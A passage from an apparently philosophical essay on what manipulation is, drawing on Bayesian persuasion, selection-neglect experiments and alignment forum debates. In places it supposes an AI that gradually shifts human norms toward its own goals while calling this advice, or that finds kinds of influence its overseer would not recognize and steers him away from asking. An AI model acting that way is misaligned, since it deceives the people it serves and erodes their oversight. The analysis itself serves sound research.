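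The lack of a common feature may also affect when manipulation is wrong. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen argues that manipulation is not *pro tanto* wrong, because no feature that would make it wrong, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He counts much ordinary tact as manipulation, including putting an insecure person at ease by non-rational means. Someone who uses the word more narrowly could accept his argument and still think most of what they call manipulation is wrong.

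### Byrnes's argument from free will

Byrnes reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he looks for what alignment researchers call a *True Name* for manipulation, meaning a definition exact enough to hold up when a powerful AI optimizes against it. He guesses that there isn't one, or at least not a useful one, partly because he thinks our ordinary concept of manipulation depends on a false picture of the will.

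On his account, people often treat their own feelings as properties of things, as when they say that diapers are gross. In the same way, when someone's movements surprise us, we see unpredictability as part of that person's nature. We may still be able to predict where the movements will end. Someone watching a man reach for his coffee can't foresee each motion of his hand but is fairly sure he will drink it, and explains this by saying that he *wants* the coffee. We then treat the want as having no cause. When we think of ourselves the same way, we get the idea of a self that originates its free choices.

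When people call an act manipulated because they trace it to someone else's will, they assume that wants have no causes. But wants do have causes, and learning about them tends to weaken our sense that a choice was free. A man who learns that a hormone from his empty stomach is making him want lunch may feel slightly like a puppet.

Byrnes infers that the better you can predict a person, the less sense it makes to ask whether you are manipulating them. Someone balancing a pile of rocks doesn't wonder whether he is letting the rocks decide. A sufficiently capable AI might come to see people in a similar way, as systems that respond predictably to whatever it does.

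People get by with many false intuitions, so this one may not matter. For example, the moon seems to follow us as we walk at night, but a NASA engineer who sees it that way can still plot a course to it. Byrnes answers that the engineer can do so because she ignores the intuition when she works and uses a better model. An AI that planned with an accurate model of people might likewise discard the idea of manipulation.

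He also thinks the word often expresses little more than disapproval, since we tend to call influence "manipulation" when we dislike it and "counsel" when we like it. People who learn to change others' desires usually describe what they do in kinder terms, as in the title of the self-help book *How to Win Friends and Influence People*. An AI that wanted to avoid manipulation, but also wanted something else very much, could gradually shift society's norms toward its goal while classifying everything it did as helpful advice.

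The argument is weaker against reason-based accounts than against the everyday picture. Noggle's definition requires a mistake in the target's thinking, and a false belief is still false even if someone could have predicted it. One commenter made a similar point by describing deception without mentioning free will: a speaker tells someone falsehoods or half-truths, and the listener forms wrong beliefs and acts on them in a way that serves the speaker.

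Byrnes replied that particular examples may not mention free will, but that a lifetime of thinking in those terms still influences our concept of manipulation. He added that he had discussed free will mainly to show that a definition might not exist. We can be confident that socks are definable even if nobody has defined them, but he thinks we can't assume the same of manipulation. The rest of his case is that each definition he has examined fails, at least for the kind of AI he studies. This is the same sort of evidence as Cohen's and has the same weakness.

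### Explaining something without manipulating

The alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong made an earlier argument that doesn't depend on free will. Suppose a well-meaning AI wants to tell you something important that is too complicated to tell in full. It will simplify, leave things out, stress the points that help you follow and play down those that would only confuse you. A clever manipulator would do the same. Requiring the AI to be truthful doesn't separate the two, since even a manipulator who has to tell the whole truth can manipulate you by choosing the order.

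Armstrong thinks the only remaining difference is whether you understand the situation better at the end. But someone has to decide what counts as better understanding and which omissions were harmless. A critic objected that teachers manage to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong replied that some religious groups regard secular schooling as indoctrination. His claim was only that anyone drawing the distinction has to rely partly on values. He added that greater understanding tends to change people's values too, and that although he generally likes those changes, he can see why people with different values would object.

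Armstrong concludes that an AI can't tell explanation from manipulation without knowing something about human values, though it may not need to know all of them. His claim is more modest than Byrnes's. He accepts that extreme manipulation is recognizably different from explanation, so designers could ban the worst practices. He also expects an AI whose values are close to ours to have less reason to manipulate us.

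### Replies to Byrnes

Another commenter on Byrnes's essay argued that he had given up too much. Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with devices such as thermostats, defines exactly what it means for a system to *control for* something. Roughly, the system acts to push an error signal toward zero. This definition doesn't require an uncaused will, because we can still ask what caused the system to control for that thing. Byrnes agreed, and wrote that a muddled everyday concept can have a well-defined related concept that captures much of what people meant. He added that it is pointless to argue about whether the word "really" refers to the related concept.

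John Wentworth, an alignment researcher whose discussion of True Names Byrnes cites, offered a reason to expect that an exact concept of manipulation exists. A general intelligence probably solves hard problems by splitting them into parts and giving each part to something like a smaller problem-solver. One solver could often do better at its own part by taking over the others. If this kept happening, the mind would never finish anything complicated. Any capable mind must therefore have some way to stop its solvers from manipulating one another, and Wentworth suspects that different minds would arrive at the same one. He admits that the argument doesn't show what it is.

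Byrnes doubts that human minds have separate parts in this sense. Someone drying a sweater to wear that evening keeps in mind that she wants to look nice, so she avoids the hottest dryer setting. For AI, he thinks this suggests only the familiar idea that a system should keep its supervisor's wishes in mind and drop plans that would offend them.

Wentworth answered that people do lose sight of their larger aims, and Byrnes said that they usually notice later and learn from it. A third participant thought something still needed explaining. A hungry person planning a trip to the store may set a reminder for his future self, but he won't consider making himself vomit so that he will be hungrier and buy more. Both plans work by influencing his later behavior, and he seems to know which kind of influence is acceptable.

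Even if Wentworth is right, the result might not transfer to people. The parts of a mind serve a goal that the whole mind already has, and that goal provides a standard for judging interference. People are often still working out what they want, which is when they are easiest to manipulate.

A more practical reply is that human judgment can settle enough cases. One commenter would tell an obedient AI not to influence him in ways he would consider manipulative, and to report anything borderline so that he could decide. If it admitted that it liked pink ponies and had been presenting the future in ways that made them look good, he could tell it to stop. Another objected that an AI that wanted ponies badly enough would look for kinds of influence that the first commenter would object to now but wouldn't recognize as manipulation when they happened. It might also steer him away from asking. The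 first commenter answered that an AI that sincerely wanted to follow the instruction wouldn't look for ways around it.

Byrnes regards relying on human judgment as giving up on an exact definition. It also doesn't remove his main worry, that an AI could slowly change the human judgments it relies on. He isn't sure how serious this is, and he declines to say whether it applies to language models.

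### Optimization pressure as one feature among several

If manipulation has no exact definition, the optimization account is false as a definition. Optimization pressure could still be a good sign of manipulation, just as fever is a good sign of infection even though some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes.

Cohen's examples give some support to this weaker claim. Daphne chose each step for its expected effect on Gabby's final choice, while the grumpy man only wanted the passerby to go away and didn't care what he did next. Defining manipulation by optimization pressure toward a particular decision therefore matches Cohen's view that Daphne's case is manipulation and the grumpy man's is not. Defining it as inducing a mistake gives the opposite result in both cases. Cohen's list also includes the intensity of an intention and the use of someone as a pawn, which are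 both close to what the optimization account describes.

The father who said Grandma would cry if his daughter didn't put on her coat hardly searched for anything to say, but most people would call his remark manipulative. Anyone who defines manipulation by optimization pressure has to explain this case away, while someone who treats that pressure as one feature in a cluster can accept it. She can still use the feature to compare two ways of training a chatbot, but she would need other evidence, such as whether the chatbot's statements were misleading, before calling either version manipulative.

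## Can selected truths manipulate a person who reasons perfectly?

Suppose a sender chooses an entirely true message purely for its effect on someone, and that person reasons about it without error. This is manipulation if optimization pressure makes influence manipulative, but it seems not to be if manipulation has to damage the target's reasoning.

Economists model a person who reasons perfectly as a *Bayesian*. She starts with a probability for each possibility and revises it according to how likely the new evidence would be if that possibility were true. Flattery, repetition and a warm tone have no effect on her unless they are evidence of something. Kamenica and Gentzkow showed in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) that someone who controls which evidence she gets can still steer her with honest evidence, even if she knows what he is doing.

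### The prosecutor and the judge

In their main example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict as often as possible. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge considers convicting an innocent person as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. (At exactly 0.5 she is indifferent, and by assumption she does what the prosecutor prefers.) The prosecutor decides whom to subpoena, which forensic tests to order and what to ask expert witnesses. He must then report the full result, and the judge knows how he designed the investigation.

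If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If he finds out the truth in every case, she convicts 30% of defendants. He can get more convictions with a deliberately imprecise investigation.

Imagine that the culprit left blood at the scene. A DNA test would settle the matter, but the prosecutor orders a blood-group test instead. It always matches a guilty defendant, and it also matches some share *x* of innocent ones. After a match, the probability of guilt is

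0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*x*).

The prosecutor wants the largest *x* that keeps this fraction at or above 0.5. That requires 0.7*x* to be no more than 0.3, so the largest value is 3/7. The test then matches 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6 of all defendants. The judge convicts 60% of them although she knows that 70% are innocent.

No other investigation would get the prosecutor more convictions. However he designs it, the judge's probabilities after hearing the result must average 0.3, the probability she started with. Here she ends up at 0 in 40% of cases and at 0.5 in the other 60%, which averages 0.3. If she were at 0.5 or above in more than 60% of cases, the average would exceed 0.3. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the prosecutor could not gain more under other rules of communication, including rules that let him be vague or say whatever he likes. A prosecutor who got convictions in 80% of such cases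 must therefore be relying on a mistake by the judge.

The judge convicts all of the guilty, who are 30% of defendants, and acquits the 40% who are innocent and don't match, so she is right 70% of the time. She would have been right just as often if she had acquitted everyone without hearing any evidence, so the investigation didn't help her. With the DNA test, she would have been right every time.

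### Has the prosecutor manipulated her?

On the optimization account, the prosecutor clearly engaged in manipulation, because he considered every possible investigation and chose the one with the highest conviction rate. He would have ordered a different test if it had led to more convictions.

Most of the reason-based accounts imply that he hasn't manipulated the judge. She deliberates, so he hasn't bypassed her reasoning. She knows which test he chose and why, so his influence isn't hidden. Her probability of 0.5 is exactly what a match supports, so he hasn't induced a mistake in Noggle's sense.

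Gorin's and Renzo's definitions are harder to apply. The test result depends partly on whether the defendant is guilty, but the prosecutor deliberately made that dependence weaker than it could have been, which might count as failing to track reasons. Whether he kept the judge from responding to her reasons depends on what a reason is. If a reason is a fact, she had a decisive reason to acquit each innocent defendant and often failed to act on it, but if a reason has to be something she has evidence of, she responded perfectly.

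Kamenica and Gentzkow describe the sender as acting "with the intent of manipulating her action", though they don't define the word. It seems out of place in some of their other examples, such as a software company offering a limited trial version or a soft drink maker holding a public taste test. Suppose the software company designs its trial to sell as many copies as possible, and customers can see exactly what the trial includes. This has the same structure as the prosecutor's investigation, but few people would call it manipulation. The prosecutor's conduct probably seems worse because he is neglecting a public duty to find the truth and sending innocent people to prison. Both would be serious faults even if he had manipulated nobody.

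The optimization account's defenders could answer that the prosecutor still exploits a weakness in the judge's position. If she could commit in advance to convicting only when the probability of guilt was at least 0.9, he would have to order a test that matched no more than 1 in 21 innocent defendants, and she would be right about 97% of the time. But in the model she can't commit. Once she has seen a match that makes guilt even slightly more likely than not, convicting is the better choice, and the prosecutor knows it. Her inability to commit is a disadvantage, but it isn't a flaw in her reasoning. She is like a customer who can't credibly threaten to leave the shop, and exploiting that seems closer to hard bargaining than to manipulation.

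### Choosing among facts already known

The prosecutor had to choose a test before he knew its result, but the campaign office in the organ donation example already knows the facts about donation and chooses which to mention.

Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* contrasts two people who write about which of two boxes contains a diamond. A *curious inquirer* examines the boxes and then writes down a conclusion. A *clever arguer* argues for the box of whichever owner pays him more. The inquirer's conclusion is evidence about the diamond because she would have written something else if the boxes had looked different, while the arguer's is evidence only of who paid more.

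In a sequel, *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky (2007) supposes that the arguer may say only true things but needn't say everything he knows. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is evidence that it contains a diamond, because boxes with diamonds are more likely to have blue stamps. But if he has enough such signs to choose from, and the listener takes each statement at face value, he can make her believe whatever he likes.

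Yudkowsky explains her error with a coin that lands heads either two-thirds or one-third of the time, each being equally likely at the outset. Someone flips it ten times and reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. The listener should draw very different conclusions depending on how the speaker decided what to report:

| How the speaker chose | Probability that the coin favors heads |
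|---|---|
| Picked three flips at random before seeing any results | 89% |
| Picked three of the heads at random, as he would have whenever there were at least three | 59% |
| Reported every head | 6% |

In the top row, each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, so the odds are 8 to 1. In the bottom row, the report implies that the other seven flips were tails, so the odds become 1 to 16. In the middle row, the speaker could nearly always make this report with a heads-favoring coin, but he could also make it 70% of the time with the other coin, so it is only weak evidence. The listener has to consider how likely this speaker was to make the report, rather than how likely three heads were.

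Yudkowsky warns people not to use this as an excuse to ignore any argument they dislike. Selected evidence is usually still evidence, as the middle row shows. And someone who already knows the best arguments for her own side has no reason to think an opponent is withholding more of them.

### When silence gives the bad news away

A speaker may gain nothing by selecting facts if the listener knows enough about his position. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, models a salesman who earns a commission and has several pieces of data about his product. He can conceal any of them but can't misreport them. Milgrom proves that if disclosure costs nothing and the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back, the salesman reveals everything that matters to her decision. Milgrom credits Sanford Grossman with essentially the same argument.

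For example, suppose every used car has an inspection score from 1 to 5, all equally common, and each seller decides whether to show the buyer his certificate. A seller with a 5 will show it. The buyer then knows that a silent seller has at most a 4, and values his car at 2.5, the average of the remaining scores. Sellers with a 3 or a 4 then do better by showing their certificates. That leaves the 1s and 2s, with an average of 1.5, so sellers with a 2 show theirs as well. Anyone still silent must have a 1. Vague claims fail to mislead the buyer for the same reason. If a salesman tells her that his product "meets or exceeds" a standard, she assumes that it only just meets it.

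The optimization account implies that these sellers manipulated the buyer, because they chose what to show her for its effect on her response. They care only about the price and would hide their certificates if that raised it. But the implication is awkward, because they end up telling her everything and she is never wrong about a car.

The argument assumes that the buyer can check what the salesman tells her, knows what he wants her to do, knows that he has the information, and draws the skeptical conclusion when he is silent. These assumptions often fail outside the model.

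Suppose instead that half of all sellers never had their cars inspected and can't prove it. A silent seller might now have nothing to show, so sellers whose cars are worth 1 or 2 can stay silent too and be mistaken for them. Uninspected cars are worth 3 on average, and the buyer values a silent seller's car at about 2.6. A seller whose car is worth 1 gains a good deal from this, at the expense of honest sellers who have no certificate. The buyer still reasons perfectly and is right on average, but she overvalues the worst cars. It is hard to say that their sellers misled her, though, because she would have valued the car at 3 before she met any of them, and their silence moved her closer to the truth.

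Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman then reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that every omitted fact is no better than the weakest one reported. This fits a 100-word appeal, which might have room for four facts out of twenty. A reader who understood how the four were chosen would learn less than she would from all twenty, but the selection wouldn't fool her.

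A person who reasons perfectly may even be glad that someone has selected facts for her when a message has room for only a few. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models firms and political campaigns that use personal data to decide what to tell each person, and finds that both the senders and the recipients can benefit. The outcome depends partly on how much the senders compete and whether people are wary of the data collection.

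### A correct inference from a false premise

Many readers of the donor appeal probably don't realize that the office chose which facts to include. A small change to the prosecutor example shows how much this matters.

Suppose the prosecutor compares each defendant with the culprit on five unrelated traits, such as blood group, shoe size and hair color. A guilty defendant matches on all five, while an innocent one has a 3 in 7 chance of matching on each. The prosecutor reports one match and keeps quiet about everything else. About 94% of innocent defendants match on at least one trait, so he can report a match for about 96% of all defendants. The judge thinks he ran a single test, so she calculates that the probability of guilt is 0.5, and convicts. The true probability, given how he chose what to report, is 0.31.

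The judge still calculates correctly, and the match is real. But the conviction rate is now far above 60%, the most that anyone could get from a judge who reasoned well and understood the procedure. She goes wrong because she has a false belief about how the prosecutor came to report the match, and he relies on that belief. US law prohibits this tactic. As Kamenica and Gentzkow point out, the Supreme Court ruled in *Brady v. Maryland* that prosecutors must disclose material evidence favorable to the accused, which would include the mismatches.

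Defenders of a reason-based account can therefore count hidden selection as manipulation without mentioning optimization in their definition. A sender who conceals the selection misleads the target about what his message is evidence for, and her error affects whatever she infers from it. If the office's winning draft of the donor appeal left out a serious drawback, a reader who assumes that the writer included the most important considerations will think the case for joining the register is stronger than it is. She can make this mistake even though every sentence in the appeal is true and every step of her reasoning is sound.

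The case of the two identical appeals is less clear. The office's readers trust its choice of facts too much, but if the text happens to leave out nothing important, they have no false beliefs about donation. The office still risked misleading them. Whether that counts as manipulation depends on whether the definition covers attempts and recklessness, or only cases where readers end up with such false beliefs.

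The two kinds of account still differ on other readers. Someone who sees the words "campaign office" on the letterhead may assume that the office picked whatever was most likely to persuade her, and discount the appeal accordingly. The office has not misled her, but it optimized her message just as hard. The accounts also differ if all 1,024 drafts state the same facts in different words. Choosing among those drafts can't mislead a Bayesian about donation, because the office has hidden nothing relevant from her. The choice might still sway an ordinary reader, and a reason-based account would require a separate look at how she responded to the phrasing.

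### Telling people about the selection

If concealment is the problem, telling people about the selection would solve it for a Bayesian who learned exactly how the sender chose. Experiments suggest that disclosure works much less well for other people.

Many people don't treat silence as bad news. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) studied a simple game in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. Senders disclosed favorable information and withheld the unfavorable. Many receivers weren't skeptical enough about what senders withheld, unless they got repeated feedback. Senders predicted this accurately, and they withheld more when they expected receivers to be more credulous. *Everyday Econometricians* (Barron, Huck and Jehiel, 2024) found strong evidence of a similar neglect of selection in an investment game where people learned from others'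 outcomes.

López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, varied what people knew about the selection. Each of 186 students had a virtual urn in which the share of red balls was equally likely to be 10%, 40% or 60%. In each of ten rounds, a computer drew five balls and showed the student every red one, but each blue one only 10% of the time. The student then guessed the share of red balls, with a chance of winning 10 euros for a correct guess. If the guesses matched the true frequencies, about a third of them would be 60%.

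| What the students knew | Guesses of 60% |
|---|---|
| The exact rule for showing balls | 31.3% |
| Only that they would not see some of the draws | 53.1% |
| Nothing about the selection | 56.6% |

Telling students that some draws would be missing made little difference. They often saw mostly or only red balls, even though they knew that no urn was more than 60% red. That should have made them suspicious, but they became more confident as the rounds went on and were about as confident as the students who knew the rule.

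Knowing the rule isn't always enough either. In Enke's *What You See Is All There Is* (2020), participants estimated the average of six numbers that a computer drew from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed all the remaining numbers on the side the participant had guessed, adding some from the other side if there were fewer than three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could begin.

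Suppose someone first sees 130, guesses "above", and is then shown 110, 130 and 150. The four visible numbers average 130, but the two missing ones must be below 100 and are 70 on average, so the best estimate of the average of all six is 110. A substantial fraction of participants averaged only the numbers they could see. More participants ignored the missing numbers when Enke made the calculation harder, even though working out what those numbers were likely to be was no harder. This may explain why the students who knew the rule did so well in the urn experiment, where they only had to choose among three answers. An on-screen reminder to consider the unseen numbers cut the neglect by about half. Enke concludes that for many people the missing information doesn't come to mind.

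Warnings have also had limited success with real persuasive messages. In *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, Carrella, Simchon and colleagues warned people when they saw political ads tailored to their personalities, but the tailored ads remained more persuasive. This problem differs from missing facts, since an ad can suit someone's personality without leaving anything out, and knowing that it does may not tell them how to correct for it.

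These results suggest that a short notice on the donor appeal would not help readers much. If the office wrote at the bottom that it had tested 1,024 drafts and mailed the one with the highest predicted sign-ups, readers would know that it had selected the message but not what it had left out, much like the students who knew only that some draws were missing. Even a Bayesian would need some idea of what the other drafts contained to correct for the selection.

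Medical research has a better form of disclosure. Kamenica and Gentzkow note that leading biomedical journals consider a randomized trial only if the researchers registered it publicly before enrolling anyone. A reader can then compare the published results with the plan and see what is missing. Another remedy is to hear from someone with the opposite aim. Yudkowsky thinks two clever arguers are almost as useful as one curious inquirer when there are only two possible answers, because for each piece of evidence, one of them will have a motive to mention it. Both remedies help a reader find the missing facts, so she doesn't have to estimate how much to discount the ones she has.

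If the office disclosed everything and its readers understood it, the readers would be in the position of the judge in the original prosecutor example. The office might still get more sign-ups than a curious inquirer would, but it would no longer be relying on a mistake. On most reason-based accounts, the appeal would no longer be manipulative, but on the optimization account it still would be, because disclosure doesn't change how the office chose it. Someone who finds that implausible could narrow the account to cover only optimization that the target doesn't know about, but then whether a message was manipulative would depend partly on what the target believed, not only on the process that produced it.

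## Teaching that is optimized, and manipulation that is not

When a chemistry teacher explains why ice floats and sees blank faces, she tries another explanation, and the next year she starts with the one that worked. She chooses what to say for its expected effect on her students, so if that is enough to make a message manipulative, her ordinary teaching counts as manipulation.

### Why an explainer has to aim at something

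Byrnes raises this problem in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* to explain why he rejects an adviser with no stake in what people end up wanting. He thinks the most important use of future AI will be to discover true and important things, especially about how to keep superhuman AI safe, and explain them to people. He expects an AI that didn't care what people believed afterward to produce either slop or something nobody could follow. He would prefer "a disagreeable nerd" that wants people to understand, notices where they are confused and plans how to set them straight.

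Explaining a new idea is hard without this kind of planning. A listener can misunderstand in ways nobody predicted, so the explainer has to find out what she now believes, compare it with the idea, and try something else if the two differ. The kitchen salesman handled his customer's objections in much the same way. In both conversations, one person keeps steering toward an end state whatever the other says, which is what Flint means by optimization.

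Explaining facts can also change what people want. If an AI gets a team of engineers to understand why their design is dangerous, they will probably stop wanting to build it, and the AI can predict this. Byrnes concludes that he can't get the explanations he needs without some optimization that bears on people's desires.

The commenter who favors myopic advisers accepts that they would explain some things badly, but thinks they could still help a great deal by answering people's questions. Such an adviser still has to choose words people will understand, so it is also optimizing, though for a narrower target than Byrnes's explainer.

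Some tutoring software carries out the search explicitly. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for teaching Python programming to high school students in Taipei. The system estimates each student's starting performance, how well she could eventually perform and how fast she learns, partly by having a language model assess her attempts at exercises and her chats with a tutoring chatbot. It then simulates many possible sequences of easier and harder exercises, picks the one with the highest predicted performance, and gives her the first exercise in it. It plans again after she finishes that exercise.

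The researchers randomly assigned students at ten schools to this system or to a fixed sequence that ran from easy to hard. Both groups had the same chatbot and lessons. After five months, the 770 students in the analysis took a written exam in person without AI help, and those with the optimized sequence scored 0.15 standard deviations higher.

This is close to how the campaign office chose its organ donation appeal. The gains seem to have come from increasing students' engagement, which many video recommenders maximize. *Exploring the "Banality" of Deception in Generative AI* (2026) makes the similar point that deception is hard to separate from assistance when both use the same means.

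If the optimization account covers only pressure toward one answer to a question that is the target's to decide, the software doesn't count as manipulative, because students don't get to decide what a line of Python does. This restriction doesn't exempt Byrnes's explainer, though, because whether to build the design is the engineers' decision.

Choosing the most effective wording can be manipulative even though an explainer has to use some wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a surgeon who has to describe the risks of an operation somehow. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than one described as having a 10% fatality rate. The entry compares this to a man on a crowded subway car, who can't avoid bumping into people but still isn't entitled to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as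 it closes. So if the chemistry teacher's choice of words is innocent, it must be because of her aim or because her students have accepted her help.

### Aiming at the truth instead of one answer

Suppose a tutor and an advocate each write to a listener about a claim X, which she thinks is as likely to be true as false. The tutor argues for X with probability 0.95 if it is true and 0.05 if it is false. The advocate's client wants people to believe X, so the advocate argues for it with probability 0.95 whether or not it is true. Each tries 1,024 drafts on test readers and sends the listener the most convincing one.

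If the listener knows how the tutor works and receives an argument for X from him, her probability that X is true should become

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05) = 0.95.

If the argument comes from the advocate, the 0.05 becomes 0.95 and her probability stays at 0.5. There are also people in between, such as a partisan who prefers to argue for X but sometimes can't bring himself to do it when X is false:

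| Sender | Argues for X if it is true | Argues for X if it is false | Listener's probability after an argument for X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tutor | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Partisan | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Advocate | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

These figures assume that the listener's only evidence is that a sender argued for X. Polish doesn't change them, because all three senders could have polished their letters equally. But polish may affect a less careful listener. If a polished letter leaves her 99% sure of X whoever wrote it, she is slightly too confident after the tutor's letter and far too confident after the advocate's.

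This suggests a repair to the optimization account. The original test for optimization pressure is whether the sender would switch to a different message if that message would produce the response. The tutor and the advocate both would. The repaired test is whether the sender would still try to get the listener to believe X if X were false. The advocate would, but the tutor almost certainly wouldn't. Unlike the proposal that honest advice should turn out differently for different listeners, the repaired test allows a tutor to bring everyone to the same conclusion, as long as he would have argued for another one if the facts had been different.

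*AI Deception* (2023), a survey of examples and risks, defines deception similarly. It counts an AI system as deceptive if optimizing for something other than truth leads the system to regularly behave in ways that tend to create false beliefs. The definition doesn't require the system to have beliefs or goals.

A tutor could pass the repaired test and still treat his listener badly. Suppose he discovers that ridicule changes minds faster than explanation, so he ridicules anyone who rejects a claim he has good evidence for. The beliefs his listener adopts are true 95% of the time, but she holds them because she is afraid of looking stupid. Klenk, in *Interpersonal Manipulation*, would call this tutor careless, because he would have used ridicule whether or not it showed her reasons to believe the claim.

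A person can avoid this kind of carelessness without being kind. In one of Klenk's examples, a marketer puts up a poster describing the actual benefits of a new medication. She isn't manipulating the people who walk past, even if she doesn't care about their lives. Likewise, a tutor who dislikes his students and works only for the money can teach them without manipulating them.

To rule out ridicule, the repair has to require the tutor to aim at the listener's understanding of the reasons for X, rather than just her belief in it. This makes the account more plausible but somewhat less distinctive, because a designer can no longer tell whether a system is manipulative just by checking whether its score includes people's responses. She also has to decide which responses count as understanding, which requires something like a reason-based account.

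This version of the repair fits the suggestion that an AI should optimize for people's understanding of the arguments but not for their conclusion. The AI would explain the danger to the engineers as clearly as it could and leave the decision to them. It would also have to explain the opposing arguments, or it could mislead them by filtering the evidence. In some subjects, though, understanding and conclusion can't be separated. If a student says she follows every step of a proof but thinks the theorem is false, her teacher will infer that she hasn't followed it.

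Sincere people who are wrong raise a different difficulty. One commenter on Byrnes's essay points out that a conspiracy theorist can be exactly like the disagreeable nerd, eager to clear up everyone's confusion, and asks how anyone could tell from the inside which one they are. Someone convinced that the moon landings were fake would be about as likely to argue for this if it were false as if it were true, so a listener should give his argument no more weight than the advocate's. But few people would say that he is manipulating anyone. The repair therefore has to depend on whether the sender would change sides if he came to believe that X was false. A sender can pass that test and still be a useless source of information, which matters for AI systems because their developers may train them on other people's mistakes.

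This assumes there is a truth for the tutor to aim at. Max Harms, replying to Byrnes, said he would be happy for an AI to tell him that a store is closed, but wouldn't want it to change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. The stories might all be true. Some philosophers think there is a correct amount to care about pigs, but they don't agree on what it is, so nobody can say how often an AI argues for the right amount. The AI could still aim to give Harms an accurate picture of how pigs live, but that aim wouldn't determine whether it should use statistics, which leave most people unmoved, or a film, which might upset him for weeks.

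### Asking permission first

Some optimized influence is harmless even though it teaches nothing. A man who looks at his phone in bed asks an assistant to send him whatever message will get him to put it down. The assistant tries twenty and keeps the one that works best, a photograph of his daughter. The message is strongly optimized for one action and works through his feelings, but it doesn't seem manipulative, apparently because he asked for it.

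One commenter on Byrnes's essay generalizes from cases like this, arguing that influence that would otherwise be manipulation becomes guidance, therapy or life coaching when the person consents to it. Another replies that a fair number of people who consent to coaching or therapy later feel that the coach or therapist manipulated them. This second commenter sees consent as the client's prediction, based on what she knows of the coach, that she will find the changes beneficial, and not as a promise to regard anything the coach does as help.

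Suppose the most effective message for the man with the phone had been a false warning that his employer was monitoring his screen at night. He asked for whatever worked, but he would have reason to complain, because he had agreed to the goal and not to every means of reaching it. The assistant could ask him to approve each message in advance, though a message he has already approved may not work as well.

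*Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in the design of social robots. When users choose a robot's settings themselves, the changes are intentional and potentially more transparent. But choosing takes effort and disadvantages people who lack the time, expertise or confidence to do it well, so designers often let the robot make some adjustments itself. The researchers cite evidence that students learned more from a personalized robot tutor in the room with them than from one that was only a voice or an image on a screen. They also warn that this physical presence may make people easier to influence.

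An app's designers could optimize for consent itself by testing 1,024 versions of a permission request and showing the one that most people accept. Someone who defines manipulation as influence without consent would have to explain which kinds of consent count in order to say what is wrong with this. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, many medical ethicists think that consent obtained through manipulation is invalid. If they are right, the definition is circular, because we need to know what manipulation is before we can tell whether someone has validly consented.

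Ordinary teaching doesn't require consent either. A passerby who warns a stranger about ice on the steps doesn't ask permission first, and small children don't agree to learn arithmetic. A third commenter would therefore require an AI to get consent only when it changes a person's preferences. When it corrects their predictions, it would only have to be honest. The commenter would probably let an AI make them enjoy salads more than burgers, but would want it to ask first. This rule seems sensible for salads, but it is harder to apply to Harms's pigs, because the same stories would correct his beliefs about farms and change his preferences.

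### Whether the person would endorse it

Another way to separate help from manipulation is to ask whether the target would endorse the influence after thinking about it. Byrnes thinks this judgment should come before the influence, because a brainwashed person will by definition be happy to have been brainwashed.

Even a person's sound judgment in hindsight may not settle whether she was manipulated. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers to her and makes her better at examining her own choices. She may later be grateful, with good reason, but this doesn't show that the teacher didn't manipulate her. If Sarah Buss is right that some manipulation is valuable, as in the early stages of romance, people can also endorse an influence they recognize as manipulation. Endorsement may therefore be better evidence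 of whether manipulation was wrong than of whether it took place.

Defenders of this repair could appeal to what the person would conclude after ideal reflection. Byrnes doubts that this question always has a definite answer. He wonders whether someone with unlimited time to think would go mad, and how many people would arrive at true beliefs.

Another commenter starts from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's principle that, roughly, people should defer to their own future opinions. There are exceptions, such as the opinions they expect to have when drunk or after someone has gaslit them. The commenter calls a process of changing one's mind *legitimate* if it isn't one of these exceptions. Many people don't want to try heroin, although they know they would enjoy it and want more, because they don't consider that change legitimate. The commenter admits that what makes a process legitimate is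 still a big question. Byrnes thought "legitimate" was a more helpful word than "manipulation", but not an exact definition.

Another commenter tentatively describes a more elaborate proposal from the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. The AI considers all the actions it could take and the future version of the person that would result from each. It takes an action only if these future selves, on the whole, approve of it. Suppose an advertisement is so persuasive that anyone who sees it will want to fill the world with paperclips. The future self who saw it approves of showing it. But the many selves who didn't see it can ask an honest AI what the future would look like if it were shown, and nearly all of them are appalled, so the AI doesn't show it.

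This deals with brainwashing better than asking one person afterward, because the brainwashed self is only one of many future selves consulted. But the outcome depends on how much weight each future gets. If one experience would make someone care more about cats, and nothing would make her care more about dogs, the AI has to decide how much weight to give the futures that include that experience. The commenter sees reasons for half, more than half, or less.

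### Manipulation without a search

Teaching suggests that optimization isn't sufficient for manipulation. It might still be necessary, but in three kinds of cases someone seems to manipulate a target without optimizing the message.

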